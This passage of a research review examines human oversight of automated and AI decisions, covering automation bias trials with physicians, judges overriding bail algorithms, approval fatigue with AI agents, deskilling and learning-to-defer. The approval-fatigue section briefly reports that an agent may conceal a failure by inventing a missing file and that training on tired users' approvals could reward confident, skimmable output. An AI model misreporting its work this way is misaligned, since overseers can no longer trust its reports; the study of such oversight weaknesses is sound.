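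Some errors come from misleading evidence and others from whoever reads it, and breast screening provides examples of both. *Deep Neural Networks Improve Radiologists' Performance in Breast Cancer Screening* (2019) describes a mammogram that both the human readers and the model rated as very likely to show cancer, although the biopsy found a benign abnormality. Reading such an image twice does not help much, because the image itself is misleading. In another case, the readers gave consistently low scores for malignancy while the model's score was 0.59. The researchers suggest that a tired reader may overlook one of several suspicious findings when others are more obvious. The model could not yet combine information about changes across several images. Models have improved greatly since 2019, but the distinction between the two kinds of error still applies.

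The best partner for a person may not be the most accurate machine. Strigini and colleagues note that software that is especially good at finding the cancers readers tend to miss could be very useful even if it did much worse on most others. In their example, which uses invented but realistic figures, 90% of cancers are easy to detect and 10% are difficult, and the reader and software together miss 18.9% of all cancers. If the software missed only a tenth as many of the easy cancers, that figure would fall only to 18.7%, because the reader finds most of them with or without a prompt. The same improvement on the difficult cancers would reduce it to 17.1%. Likewise, a pharmacist who makes more errors than a doctor overall could be the better backstop for a machine if she knows the drug interactions it overlooks.

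A catch rate therefore depends on both the person and the machine being checked. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) showed what can happen when only one member of a pair improves. They simulated a car driven by a neural network, with a separate automatic safety monitor that braked when it detected an imminent collision. They tested the network at five stages of training in 2,400 scenarios and left the monitor unchanged.

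In the easiest traffic, further training cut the crashes the driver would have caused without the monitor from 0.50 to 0.29 per kilometre. But the share of those crashes the monitor prevented fell from 76% to 57%, so the driver and monitor together crashed slightly more often than before. Averaged over all traffic conditions, crashes with the monitor rose from 0.154 to 0.174 per kilometre. The driver had learned to avoid many of the situations the monitor could handle, so those it could not handle made up a larger share of the ones that remained.

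The simulated car was far worse than any real one, and its monitor was software, so the figures are weak evidence of how often this happens with human reviewers. They do show that it can happen. If an update cuts the renewal machine's misses from 400 to 200 but the doctor's catch rate falls from 60% to 10%, the number of unsafe renewals that get past both rises from 160 to 180.

### Double counting

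A doctor who sees the machine's answer before she decides has to combine it with her own view. How much weight she should give to agreement or disagreement depends on whether she and the machine had the same evidence. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) model this problem mathematically in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*.

One of their examples concerns a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If only one of them has examined the patient and raises a flag, the chance of disease is 6.5%. If both raise a flag and their evidence is independent, the chance is 83.1%. But if the AI has processed the same X-ray as the doctor and always reaches the same answer, its agreement adds no information and the chance is still 6.5%. A doctor who treats that agreement as independent confirmation will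 put the chance at 83.1%, a mistake economists call correlation neglect.

In the general model, the person and the AI each estimate an unknown quantity from a collection of small clues. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. Evidence has a precision, which grows with the number of clues. Let k be the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, h that of the person's evidence and a that of the AI's, and let T stand for k + h + a. The expected squared errors are

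- person alone: 1/(k + h)
- AI alone: 1/(k + a)
- person who sees the AI's estimate and ignores the overlap: 1/T + 2λa/T²

The first part of the last formula is the error the pair would have if they shared no clues. The second part is the error that overlap adds, partly because shared clues bring no new information and partly because the person counts them twice. A person who accounted correctly for the overlap when using the AI's estimate would never do worse than they or the AI would alone.

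If the person does count twice, the best arrangement depends on the overlap and on how good the AI is. The values in the table come from the formulas with k equal to h, and the AI's precision is given as a multiple of the person's.

| Overlap (λ) | Person alone is best | The pair is best | AI alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | never | below about 1.55 | above about 1.55 |
| 67% | below 0.68 | from 0.68 to about 1.10 | above about 1.10 |
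| 85% | below 1 | never | above 1 |

When a person's evidence overlaps little with an AI's, she can improve on an AI that is considerably better than she is, even though she combines the evidence badly. At 67% overlap, she can do so only if the AI is at most about 10% more precise than she is, and at 85% she never can. A weak AI can also make a good doctor's decisions worse. If she already has more than half of the AI's clues, its advice does harm until the AI is strong enough for the new clues to outweigh her double counting of the shared ones.

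Amin and colleagues argue that the overlap depends mainly on the field of work and will stay about the same as AI improves. If a system draws more clues at random from the same pool of records, the share that the doctor already has won't change much. The AI's precision still rises, so in their model leaving the doctor out eventually becomes better, unless she learns to combine the evidence better. But new sensors could change the overlap, and so could a doctor who questioned the patient instead of rereading the record. Developers could also train systems to predict what doctors miss instead of what they already know.

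These thresholds are not ready for use in a hospital. Amin and colleagues leave the measurement of overlap in real settings to later work, and the person in their model makes only one kind of mistake, since she knows exactly how reliable she and the AI are. She also makes the final estimate in every case, which is closer to receiving advice than to supervising decisions that take effect by default. Reviewers can still take some guidance from the model. A reviewer who disagrees with the machine after reading the same record has probably read it less well. But the machine's greater accuracy on other patients is a much weaker reason to defer to it when she disagrees because of something the patient told her.

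### Should a better judge's verdict replace one's own?

Philosophers dispute a similar question about human experts. Linda Zagzebski argued in *Epistemic Authority* (2012) that if someone is more likely than I am to find the truth about a subject, that person's belief should replace my own reasons, not just add to them as further evidence. She calls this preemption. It resembles Joseph Raz's account of political authority, in which a legitimate order replaces a citizen's own reasons about what to do.

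The main support for preemption is the track-record argument. A patient who always follows a doctor who is right 96% of the time will be right 96% of the time. If his own reasons sometimes lead him to decide against the doctor's view, he will presumably be right less often, because he is the less reliable judge. This is a general version of the objection at the start of the section, and the doctor who overrode the machine at every disagreement shows why it is persuasive.

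In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) considers whether the argument carries over to AI systems that outperform experts. It seems even stronger there, since they don't get tired and their records can be very good. But Lange thinks the usual objections to preemption also become stronger. An authority may not have considered everything the other person knows. Users can't easily tell what an opaque system has taken into account, and its good record may lead them to assume that their own reasons are already included. In the prescription case, a doctor might dismiss her worry about a supplement because she supposes that such an accurate machine must already have that information.

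Another objection, from Jennifer Lackey, is that preemption can trap people in irrational or corrupt communities. Someone who has set aside all her own reasons in favour of a bad authority's word has little basis left for noticing that the authority is bad. Lange considers this worse with AI, because a system shows no hesitation or self-doubt and gives no reasoning that users can examine. That is too sweeping, since many systems report their confidence and chatbots explain their answers. But the worry remains, because stated confidence can be wrong and explanations can mislead.

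Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, argue that AI systems cannot have genuine epistemic expertise, and so reject the view that people are obliged to rely on a highly accurate system. This may matter a good deal for who should answer for a decision, but it doesn't settle when to override the system. Even though a thermometer has no expertise, a nurse should trust its reading over her hand on the patient's forehead.

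The alternative to preemption is the total evidence view, on which an authority's verdict counts heavily but a person weighs it together with her own reasons. Lange defends a version for AI. The user defers to a recognised AI authority unless

1. the question lies outside the area in which the system has proved reliable,
2. there is evidence of bias or recurring errors,
3. a comparably reliable person or system disagrees, or
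4. the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

In practice this is fairly close to preemption, because in ordinary cases the user defers. A supporter of Zagzebski could probably accept the first three exceptions too, since they give grounds for doubting the system without relying on the user's own opinion of the case. The main disagreement is about the fourth. On a strict preemption view, the doctor would have to set aside the patient's pregnancy once the machine had approved the drug, which seems plainly wrong if the machine had no record of it. The track-record argument fails here because the 96% figure is an average over all patients, and the doctor knows that this patient differs from most of them in a way that matters.

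However, Lange's fourth exception seems too broad as it stands. A doctor knows something about almost every patient that isn't in the database. If any such fact were enough for her to stop deferring to the machine, she would soon override too many of its correct decisions. When the machine errs 4% of the time, even a doctor who catches every error can override at most one in 24 correct decisions without making overall accuracy worse. The fact should also make an error by the machine likely, or at least likely enough given the harm at stake.

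The philosophers are asking what a person should believe, but a hospital has to choose which decision to act on. A doctor can still think the machine is wrong about a patient and let its decision stand, because she knows that she is usually wrong when she disagrees with it in similar cases. If she records her doubt, the hospital can later check whether she was right, and it may learn which of her objections should override the machine.

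## Do human checkers catch the machine's errors?

If a machine is wrong in 4% of cases, a doctor who reviews its decisions reduces the number of errors only if the share of wrong decisions she corrects is more than 24 times the share of right decisions she changes to wrong ones. Researchers have found that human checkers often miss the machine's errors and often override its correct decisions, though how often depends on who is checking and what that person knows about the case.

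### Why it is hard to watch a reliable machine

Bainbridge thought the operator's task was impossible because the computer was better at the job, but she also saw other obstacles. Zerilli and colleagues group her points into four difficulties: the limits of what a person can process, the limits of attention, the attitude people take to a machine that usually works, and the loss of skills they no longer use.

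A human checker's capacity to catch errors depends partly on speed. In high-frequency trading, software can make many more trades in the time a person needs to diagnose a fault. Checkers also need context. Operators who ran a plant by hand might come into the control room up to half an hour before taking over, to get a feel for the process. Someone who has only been monitoring and has to take over in a hurry lacks that context. The automatic controls may also have hidden the fault by compensating for it until it was too large to control. A doctor reviewing prescriptions has more time than a plant operator, but she has a similar problem if all she knows about a patient is the chatbot's summary.

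Bainbridge cited experiments by Norman Mackworth as evidence that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. One traditional remedy was to make operators keep a log, but she observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. In an earlier example, one in every 457 renewals that the machine let through was unsafe. A doctor who checks sixty of them a day would see an unsafe one about every eight working days.

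When a machine has worked well for a long time, people may stop checking it, which psychologists call complacency. Automation bias can affect even people who are still checking. A doctor reviewing a prescription renewal might see a kidney problem in the patient's record that ought to rule out the drug, but approve the renewal anyway because the machine did. She might also miss the kidney problem because the machine didn't flag it. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who described automation bias in the 1990s, thought people were using the machine's output as a shortcut instead of searching carefully for information.

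Complacency is worse when other work competes for a person's attention, and it seems to disappear when the machine is visibly unreliable. To some extent this is sensible. A doctor with patients waiting should spend less time checking a machine that is right 96% of the time than one that is right 60% of the time. But it means that when a machine improves, people may catch a smaller share of its errors, even if the remaining errors are no harder to spot.

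Skills fade without use. Operators usually have to take over because something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual just when they are out of practice. Bainbridge therefore thought that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, might require the most operator training.

### Doctors who see wrong advice

Researchers usually measure automation bias by giving people a machine's answers, some of them deliberately wrong, and counting how often people accept the wrong ones. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues did this with 27 radiologists. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

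Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Laboratory studies may exaggerate the problem, since no patient suffers if a participant is careless. But nearly a third of the later suggestions in this study were wrong, which gave the radiologists far more chances to become suspicious than a machine with a 4% error rate would.

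Training people to be critical of AI does not solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as ordinary medical resources. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70% of the participants chose to use the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

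Three other physicians graded the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each participant was in. The group with sound recommendations averaged 84.9% and the group with flawed ones 73.3%, a gap of 11.6 percentage points, or 14.0 after statistical adjustment. Accuracy on the single most likely diagnosis was 90.5% and 76.1% respectively, a gap of 14.4 points, or 18.3 after adjustment. These are averages over all six cases. If the three sound recommendations helped both groups equally, the raw gap in reasoning scores on the three flawed cases was about 23 points.

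However, every physician in the trial had access to AI, so the results don't show that physicians would have done better without it. Sound recommendations may have raised the scores of those who received them, so some of the gap could come from the lack of good advice rather than harm from bad advice. Physicians still did not fully make up for the machine's errors.

A second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), tested a remedy. Seventy-two AI-trained physicians worked through six cases with ChatGPT-5.1, and again three recommendations contained deliberate errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a red, amber or green light with a numerical rating, averaged from the ratings of three language models from different families. This second group scored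 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The physicians needed a sign of when the machine was wrong, and the coloured light, produced by three other models, gave them one. If the physicians mostly followed the light, those models, rather than the physicians, caught the errors. The models might also be worse at catching errors that arise naturally, because language models may find the same cases difficult, whereas a researcher can plant errors that another model would recognise. The trial tested the light and the benchmark figure together, so it is unclear how much the figure contributed.

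### An AI that got steadily worse

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, measured how well some of their participants performed unaided. They asked 48 people, 18 of them final-year medical students and the rest practising physicians, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. An AI offered an answer for each. The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing, but they had edited its answers so that nine were right in the first ten recordings, six in the second ten, five in the third and none in the last. In the last ten, the on-screen picture of the sound also didn't match what participants heard, which was a further sign of a malfunction.

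The AI was right about nine of ten recordings, but the participants were right only 81% of the time, so they made its decisions worse. They must have rejected between 9.5% and 21% of the AI's correct answers, depending on how often they caught its error. Even at the lower rate, a doctor reviewing 10,000 decisions by the machine in the running example would introduce 912 errors, more than the 400 the machine had made.

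As the AI got worse, the participants were more accurate than the AI but less accurate than people working alone. In the last block, the AI was wrong every time and the participants were right 58% of the time. Because there were only two possible answers, this means they caught 58% of the AI's errors, compared with the 50% they would have caught by guessing at random.

Half of the participants had to give their own answer before they saw the AI's. This technique, called cognitive forcing, is meant to stop people from anchoring on the machine's answer, but it didn't work here. In the last block, this group's final answers were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for the group that saw the AI's answer first. The cognitive forcing group's initial answers were still about as accurate as before, so its members must often have given up a right answer.

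The physicians also became less sure of their initial answers as the experiment went on, and this confidence fell before their trust in the AI did. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the physicians took the growing disagreement with the AI as a reason to question themselves. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned that the AI had become less reliable, and when the researchers asked directly about changes, only 18 said they had noticed.

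Real systems rarely fall from 90% accuracy to zero within 40 cases, and a subtler decline would probably be harder to notice. But doctors in a clinic would have the patient in front of them and other test results. The participants had little more than a sound, a picture of it and the patient's age group and sex, so they had few independent reasons to disagree with the system.

### Why some doctors resist

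Doctors don't always defer to AI. Orson Xu and colleagues tested nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians, with an AI that diagnosed skin conditions and explained its reasoning in plain language. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Xu's department, Columbia DBMI, describes the results, which *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. The AI's explanations improved laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when its diagnosis was right and reduced their accuracy by about 21% when the diagnosis was wrong. The physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI argued convincingly for a wrong diagnosis. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did.

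Xu thinks experts can test an explanation against what they already know, while beginners treat it as part of the evidence. The mammogram results fit this view. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of earlier research, also describes studies in which experts and more self-confident people followed wrong advice less often. Experience made no difference in the heart-sound experiment, but only 11 of its participants were experienced physicians, and few people at any level get much practice judging heart sounds from a laptop.

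The two 2026 experiments also had conflicting results on whether it helps to form an opinion before seeing the AI's. In the skin study, even physicians deferred more when they saw the AI's suggestion first. The results may differ because of how confident people were in their own opinions. Forming an opinion independently does little to catch errors if people drop it whenever it conflicts with the answer of a machine said to be 96% accurate.

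Distrust alone is not much protection either. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small study of mostly nurses, participants trusted wrong recommendations less than right ones but still accepted half of the wrong ones. A plausible recommendation that is hard to verify may be easier to accept than to challenge. By contrast, 223 dermatologists in an experiment by Küper and colleagues relied mainly on their own judgment, though they gave more weight to the AI's advice when it was correct. If a machine is three times as accurate as a doctor, a doctor who ignores it avoids its errors but makes more of her own.

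### Judges who overrule the algorithm

Some of the best evidence on wrong overrides comes from bail hearings in a large mid-Atlantic US city. Judges there see an algorithm's recommendation to release or detain each defendant and can override it. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines whether the overrides made decisions more accurate. As in New York, bail law allows judges to consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or commit a new offence before trial.

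Like Kleinberg and colleagues, they compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants. The algorithm would release the 80 with the lowest risk scores. If the judge's 80 include ten people whom the algorithm would have jailed, she must have jailed ten whom it would have released. Her overrides help if the first ten misbehave less often than the second ten would have if released.

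To estimate what the ten jailed defendants would have done, the researchers again relied on the near-random assignment of cases to judges. Suppose that, among defendants below some risk score, judges who release 80% see a misconduct rate of 12% among those they release, judges who release 85% see 13%, and judges who release 90% see 14%. Extending this trend to a judge who releases everyone gives 16%. An algorithm with its cutoff at that score would release everyone below it, so 16% is an estimate of its misconduct rate. The estimate depends on how one extends the trend, but the researchers found similar results with several methods.

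On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. The remaining 10% did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness.

The better judges would have been hard to identify in advance. They had about the same experience, demographics and political affiliations as the others, although they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They overrode the algorithm about as often, and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. Their use of facts outside the record seems to have distinguished them. When the researchers built a model that predicted the judges' decisions from recorded facts alone, the better judges outperformed the model and the weaker ones did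 worse. In a survey about money bail, the better judges gave more importance to mental health, drug use and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave more to demographic factors such as race.

The weaker judges also reacted to irrelevant events. After hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they became much more likely to jail low-risk people, which did not make their decisions more accurate.

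A court that wanted to keep only the useful overrides would therefore have to measure each judge's record, because it could learn little from a judge's experience or override rate. The finding also may not hold everywhere, since the judge in the Wisconsin trial made fewer classification errors than the algorithm would have made alone. Even a judge whose overrides do harm on average may be right to make some of them.

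People without a judge's responsibilities make similar mistakes. In *Putting a Human in the Loop*, Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova (2024) gave 292 online participants a prediction task and a choice between recommendations from an algorithm and from an equally accurate person. Participants chose the algorithm 66% of the time, and were seven percentage points more likely to choose it if they could adjust its recommendations. But they were less likely to intervene when a recommendation was among the least accurate, and allowing them to intervene made the predictions worse. Letting people override a good algorithm may still be worthwhile if they would otherwise refuse to use it, though most participants in this experiment were willing to use it without that power.

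### Child-protection staff and a faulty score

Workers at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, noticed something was wrong when a technical fault made their risk-scoring tool display the wrong score for some families for a time. The workers decide which reports of suspected abuse or neglect the county should investigate, and the tool gives each report a risk score calculated from county records. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova used the fault as a natural experiment in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020). They recalculated the scores the tool should have shown and checked whether staff treated the faulty ones differently.

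The tool influenced the workers' decisions, which changed after the county introduced it. But the workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. This is more encouraging than Virginia Eubanks's account in *Automating Inequality*, which describes workers at the same hotline who felt tempted to change their own risk estimates to match the tool's.

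The workers had several advantages over the people in the heart-sound experiment. They knew what the caller had alleged, which was not part of the score, and they could look up the family's history themselves. Approving an investigation was also an ordinary part of their job, so they were doing more than monitoring a system. A miscalculated score may also be easier to recognise than most errors, because it is likely to conflict with records the worker can read. But workers can't use those records to detect a correctly calculated score that is misleading because the records are incomplete.

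De-Arteaga and colleagues counted a score as wrong if the tool had miscalculated it, regardless of what later happened to the child. They therefore showed that staff could sense a malfunction, but did not show that staff made better decisions than a properly working tool.

### What the experiments add up to

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 comparisons from 106 experiments that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper put different measures of performance on one scale using Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the results. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

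When people outperformed the AI, the combination did better than either alone (g = 0.46). When the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Two of the experiments, which used the same design and an equally accurate AI, show both patterns.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
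| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

With the hotel reviews, the AI alone made 27 errors per hundred, and people's changes raised that to 31. With the birds, people and the AI together made ten errors per hundred, about half as many as people made alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves. If that is right, the doctor in the running example is poorly placed to judge when to overrule the machine, since it makes a third as many errors as she does.

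The type of task also mattered. Human-AI combinations did worse than the better partner alone on decisions (g = −0.27). They did slightly better on creative tasks such as writing, but this gain was based on only 34 comparisons and was not statistically significant. Designers often rely on explanations or the AI's level of confidence to help reviewers, but showing people either one made no significant difference on average.

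But the average across these experiments is a weak guide to any one hospital, because almost all of the variation between results reflected real differences rather than chance. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. The experiments therefore mostly tested AI as an adviser, and they provide less evidence about a human backstop who watches decisions take effect and occasionally intervenes.

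The experiments also appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, before most of today's AI systems existed. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the overall loss disappears if one counts only the studies from 2022 and 2023. That could mean that combinations of people and AI were improving, or it could result from having fewer studies. The same paper cites an experiment by Liu and colleagues on three tasks with examples unlike those the AI had learned from. People with the AI did no better than the AI alone, even though one might expect a person to be most useful in such cases.

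In *AutoAnalysis* (October 2026), Vaccaro and Almaatouq introduced an automated version of the meta-analysis that adds new studies as they appear. Human-AI combinations still do significantly better than people alone, but significantly worse than the better of the two working alone. As AI improves, it will be the better partner in more tasks, and adding a person to such tasks has tended to make results worse.

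People might do better if they could learn from feedback. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed the 74 papers behind the original meta-analysis and found that participants in most of the experiments never learned whether their decisions had been right. When participants did get this feedback, the human–AI combinations seemed to do somewhat better, though the evidence is tentative. The experiments may therefore underestimate what people could achieve, but they may still reflect present practice, because a doctor who approves a harmful prescription renewal often never hears about the harm.

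### Approval fatigue

AI agents give their supervisors even more to approve. An agent on a long task may ask its user for permission to run a program, change a file or send a message, then ask again a minute later. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes the resulting approval fatigue, in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Fatigue from repetition is one difficulty for the user. Another is that judging a step properly requires remembering the agent's plan, what it has already done and what might follow. This information is spread over long records that the agent produces faster than anyone can read. The user also wants the task finished, and every refusal delays her own work, whereas a doctor checking someone else's prescriptions has no personal reason to want a renewal to go through.

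Experienced programmers cope by treating an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do and by assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. These shortcuts save time and usually work, but they fail if the agent departs from its plan or the tests miss the fault. An agent may also conceal a failure, for example by inventing a file it could not find, which leaves the user reviewing a false report.

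Mitchell and colleagues worry that fatigue could make later systems harder to supervise. Developers often train models on people's approval, so if tired users approve output that sounds confident and is easy to skim, training may reward models for producing more of it. The paper presents this as a possible feedback loop and offers no new data showing that it happens. Much of its evidence about fatigue comes from programmers' own accounts, and its argument relies largely on older research into automation.

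One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, often as part of a long plan. They also think agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. This is a good reason not to count on adaptation, but it doesn't show that it won't happen.

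Employers could look for signs of fatigue in their own records. If decisions become more complicated but reviewers spend less time on each one and approve as many as before, they are probably reading less. A falling override rate is harder to interpret, because it could mean the reviewers have given up or the agent has improved. Planting known errors would help show which is true.

### Loss of skill

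Checkers may need much longer to recover lost skill than to recover from tiredness. In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies that experienced doctors performed without AI at four Polish clinics, before and after the clinics began using AI to spot growths. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the clinics introduced AI and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after.

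A fall of six percentage points is large enough to matter to patients. But the researchers did not randomly assign doctors or patients, so a change in workload or in the kinds of patients examined without AI could explain some of it. Three months is also a short time to forget a skill that took years to learn. The doctors may instead have got used to waiting for the AI to mark suspicious spots and searched less carefully without it. That habit might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill, but the missed growths would be just as dangerous.

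Evidence from other kinds of work is thinner. Mitchell and colleagues cite early findings of weaker connectivity between brain regions in people who wrote essays with a language model, but these are weak evidence that those people would be worse at catching its mistakes. Their concern about beginners is more persuasive. Bainbridge had observed that the first people to supervise automated plants were former manual operators, whose skills later generations could not be expected to acquire. Similarly, a young doctor who has always had a machine to renew prescriptions may never learn to recognise a bad prescription.

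Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or, failing that, practise on a simulator. Schlicker and colleagues note that requiring doctors to make their own assessment first might help preserve their diagnostic skills, even though it did not improve their decisions in the experiment. It would also take longer. Doctors could instead practise by handling some cases without the machine, but at the error rates in the running example, they would make about twelve errors in every hundred renewals instead of four. A hospital would do better to have them practise on old cases whose outcomes it already knows.

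## How can decisions be divided between the machine and the person?

A hospital doesn't need a doctor to review every decision the machine makes. The hospital can send the doctor only the cases the machine is unsure about, or use the machine's score to decide how many people review each case. It can have the doctor and the machine decide separately, then bring in a colleague when they disagree. Or it can let the machine handle ordinary work and call on the doctor only in an emergency, as some carmakers do with drivers. These designs require different things of the person and fail in different ways.

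### Handing over the doubtful cases

Under deferral, the person decides the doubtful cases herself instead of checking the machine's answers. The machine should hand over a case when

machine's expected loss > person's expected loss + cost of the person's time

Expected loss is the probability of an error multiplied by the harm it would do. Suppose a wrong decision does 100 units of harm and the time a doctor spends reviewing a request counts as 5 units. If the machine has a 16% chance of being wrong and the doctor has a 10% chance, their expected losses are 16 and 10. Adding the doctor's time brings her total to 15, so the machine should hand the request over. If her time counted as 7 units, her total would be 17 and the machine should keep the request. If the machine has only a 1% chance of being wrong, it should keep the request however good she is, because her time counts for more than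 the expected loss of 1 that she might prevent.

The idea of letting a machine decline to answer goes back to Chow (1970), who worked out when a pattern-recognition system should do so in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*. As *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* explains, the best policy under Chow's model is to decline whenever the expected loss from answering exceeds a fixed penalty for declining. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0.1 for declining, the system should answer only when it is at least 90% sure.

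Chow's rule gives every rejected case the same penalty, which implies that whoever receives those cases is equally good at all of them. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) replaces this fixed penalty with the person's expected error on each case, an approach it calls learning to defer. In the paper's example, a system often fails to detect melanomas without pigment. Under Chow's rule, it would pass any suspected case to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at detecting these melanomas, the system should decide, despite its uncertainty.

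Developers can also train the machine to suit the person. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) describes a simple model that has to classify two groups of cases but isn't flexible enough to fit both. If developers train it alone, it does badly on each group. But if an expert already classifies the larger group perfectly, they should let the model specialise in the smaller group and send the larger one to the expert.

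In the running example, the machine might be confident about 8,000 of the 10,000 requests and get 1% of them wrong, or 80 errors. It gets 16% of the other 2,000 wrong, or 320 errors, which brings its total to 400, or 4%. If the doctor takes the 2,000 hard requests instead, the total falls to 280 (2.8%) if she gets 10% of them wrong, or 200 errors, but rises to 480 (4.8%) if she gets 20% wrong, or 400 errors.

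Both results are compatible with her overall error rate of 12%. In the first, she would err on 12.5% of the easy requests, and in the second on 10%. A hospital therefore can't tell from her average whether deferral will help. It needs her error rate on the requests that are hard for the machine. Even if her time costs nothing, deferral helps only if that rate is below 16%.

That rate may be hard to measure, because once deferral begins, the hospital sees her answers only on the requests it hands over. *To Defer or Not to Defer* (2026) deals with systems that must learn how accurate experts are from such selective feedback, when the feedback is also delayed and the experts have a backlog. If requests arrive faster than she can handle them, each new one delays the others, and her time becomes more valuable.

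### When the machine is wrong about how sure it is

Deferral depends on the machine's confidence, so it also depends on calibration. A machine is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that it is right in about 90% of the cases to which it gives 90% confidence. Suppose the machine still makes 400 errors and is still confident about 8,000 requests, but 160 of the errors have moved from the doubtful requests to the confident ones.

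| | Machine's errors in 8,000 confident requests | Machine's errors in 2,000 doubtful requests | Total errors if the doctor decides the doubtful ones and errs in 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good confidence | 80 | 320 | 280 |
| Poor confidence | 240 | 160 | 440 |

The machine and the doctor are as accurate as before, but deferral now leads to 440 errors, more than the 400 the machine would make alone. The doctor makes 200 errors on the cases deferred to her, where the machine would have made 160, and the machine makes the other 240 on the cases it keeps.

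Being calibrated on average isn't enough either. A machine that is right 96% of the time and gives every request 96% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help choose which requests to hand over. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian et al., 2026) shows that the component that assigns cases has to be calibrated finely enough to identify which cases the person handles better and which the machine does. That becomes harder as the person's expertise grows, and it is impossible if she relies on information the system can't observe. If a patient is pregnant and the database doesn't record it, the pregnancy can't lower the machine's confidence, so the request never reaches the doctor who would have asked about it. Deferral is therefore a poor way to use a person whose main advantage is information the machine lacks.

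The machine may also be poorly calibrated for only some patients. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 patients have a rare condition, and the machine gives their requests 95% confidence but gets only 60% right. The gap is 35 percentage points for these patients but adds only about a third of a point to the average over all patients. The machine would keep all 100 requests and get 40 wrong. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites evidence that such uneven calibration makes abstaining harmful for under-represented conditions even when the overall calibration error looks small. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* proposed setting a separate threshold for each class of case when the estimated probabilities are wrong, though a hospital can do this only for groups it has thought to check.

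A machine's confidence can also become unreliable when conditions change. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested satellite image classifiers on clean images and on images degraded with effects such as cloud and motion blur. The models' confidence was a useful sign of whether they were right on clean images, but it was not a reliable guide to which degraded images to defer. On average, the models made confident errors associated with the degradation on about a tenth of the test images. A hospital that starts treating a new group of patients could have the same problem, and the machine's confidence might not reveal it.

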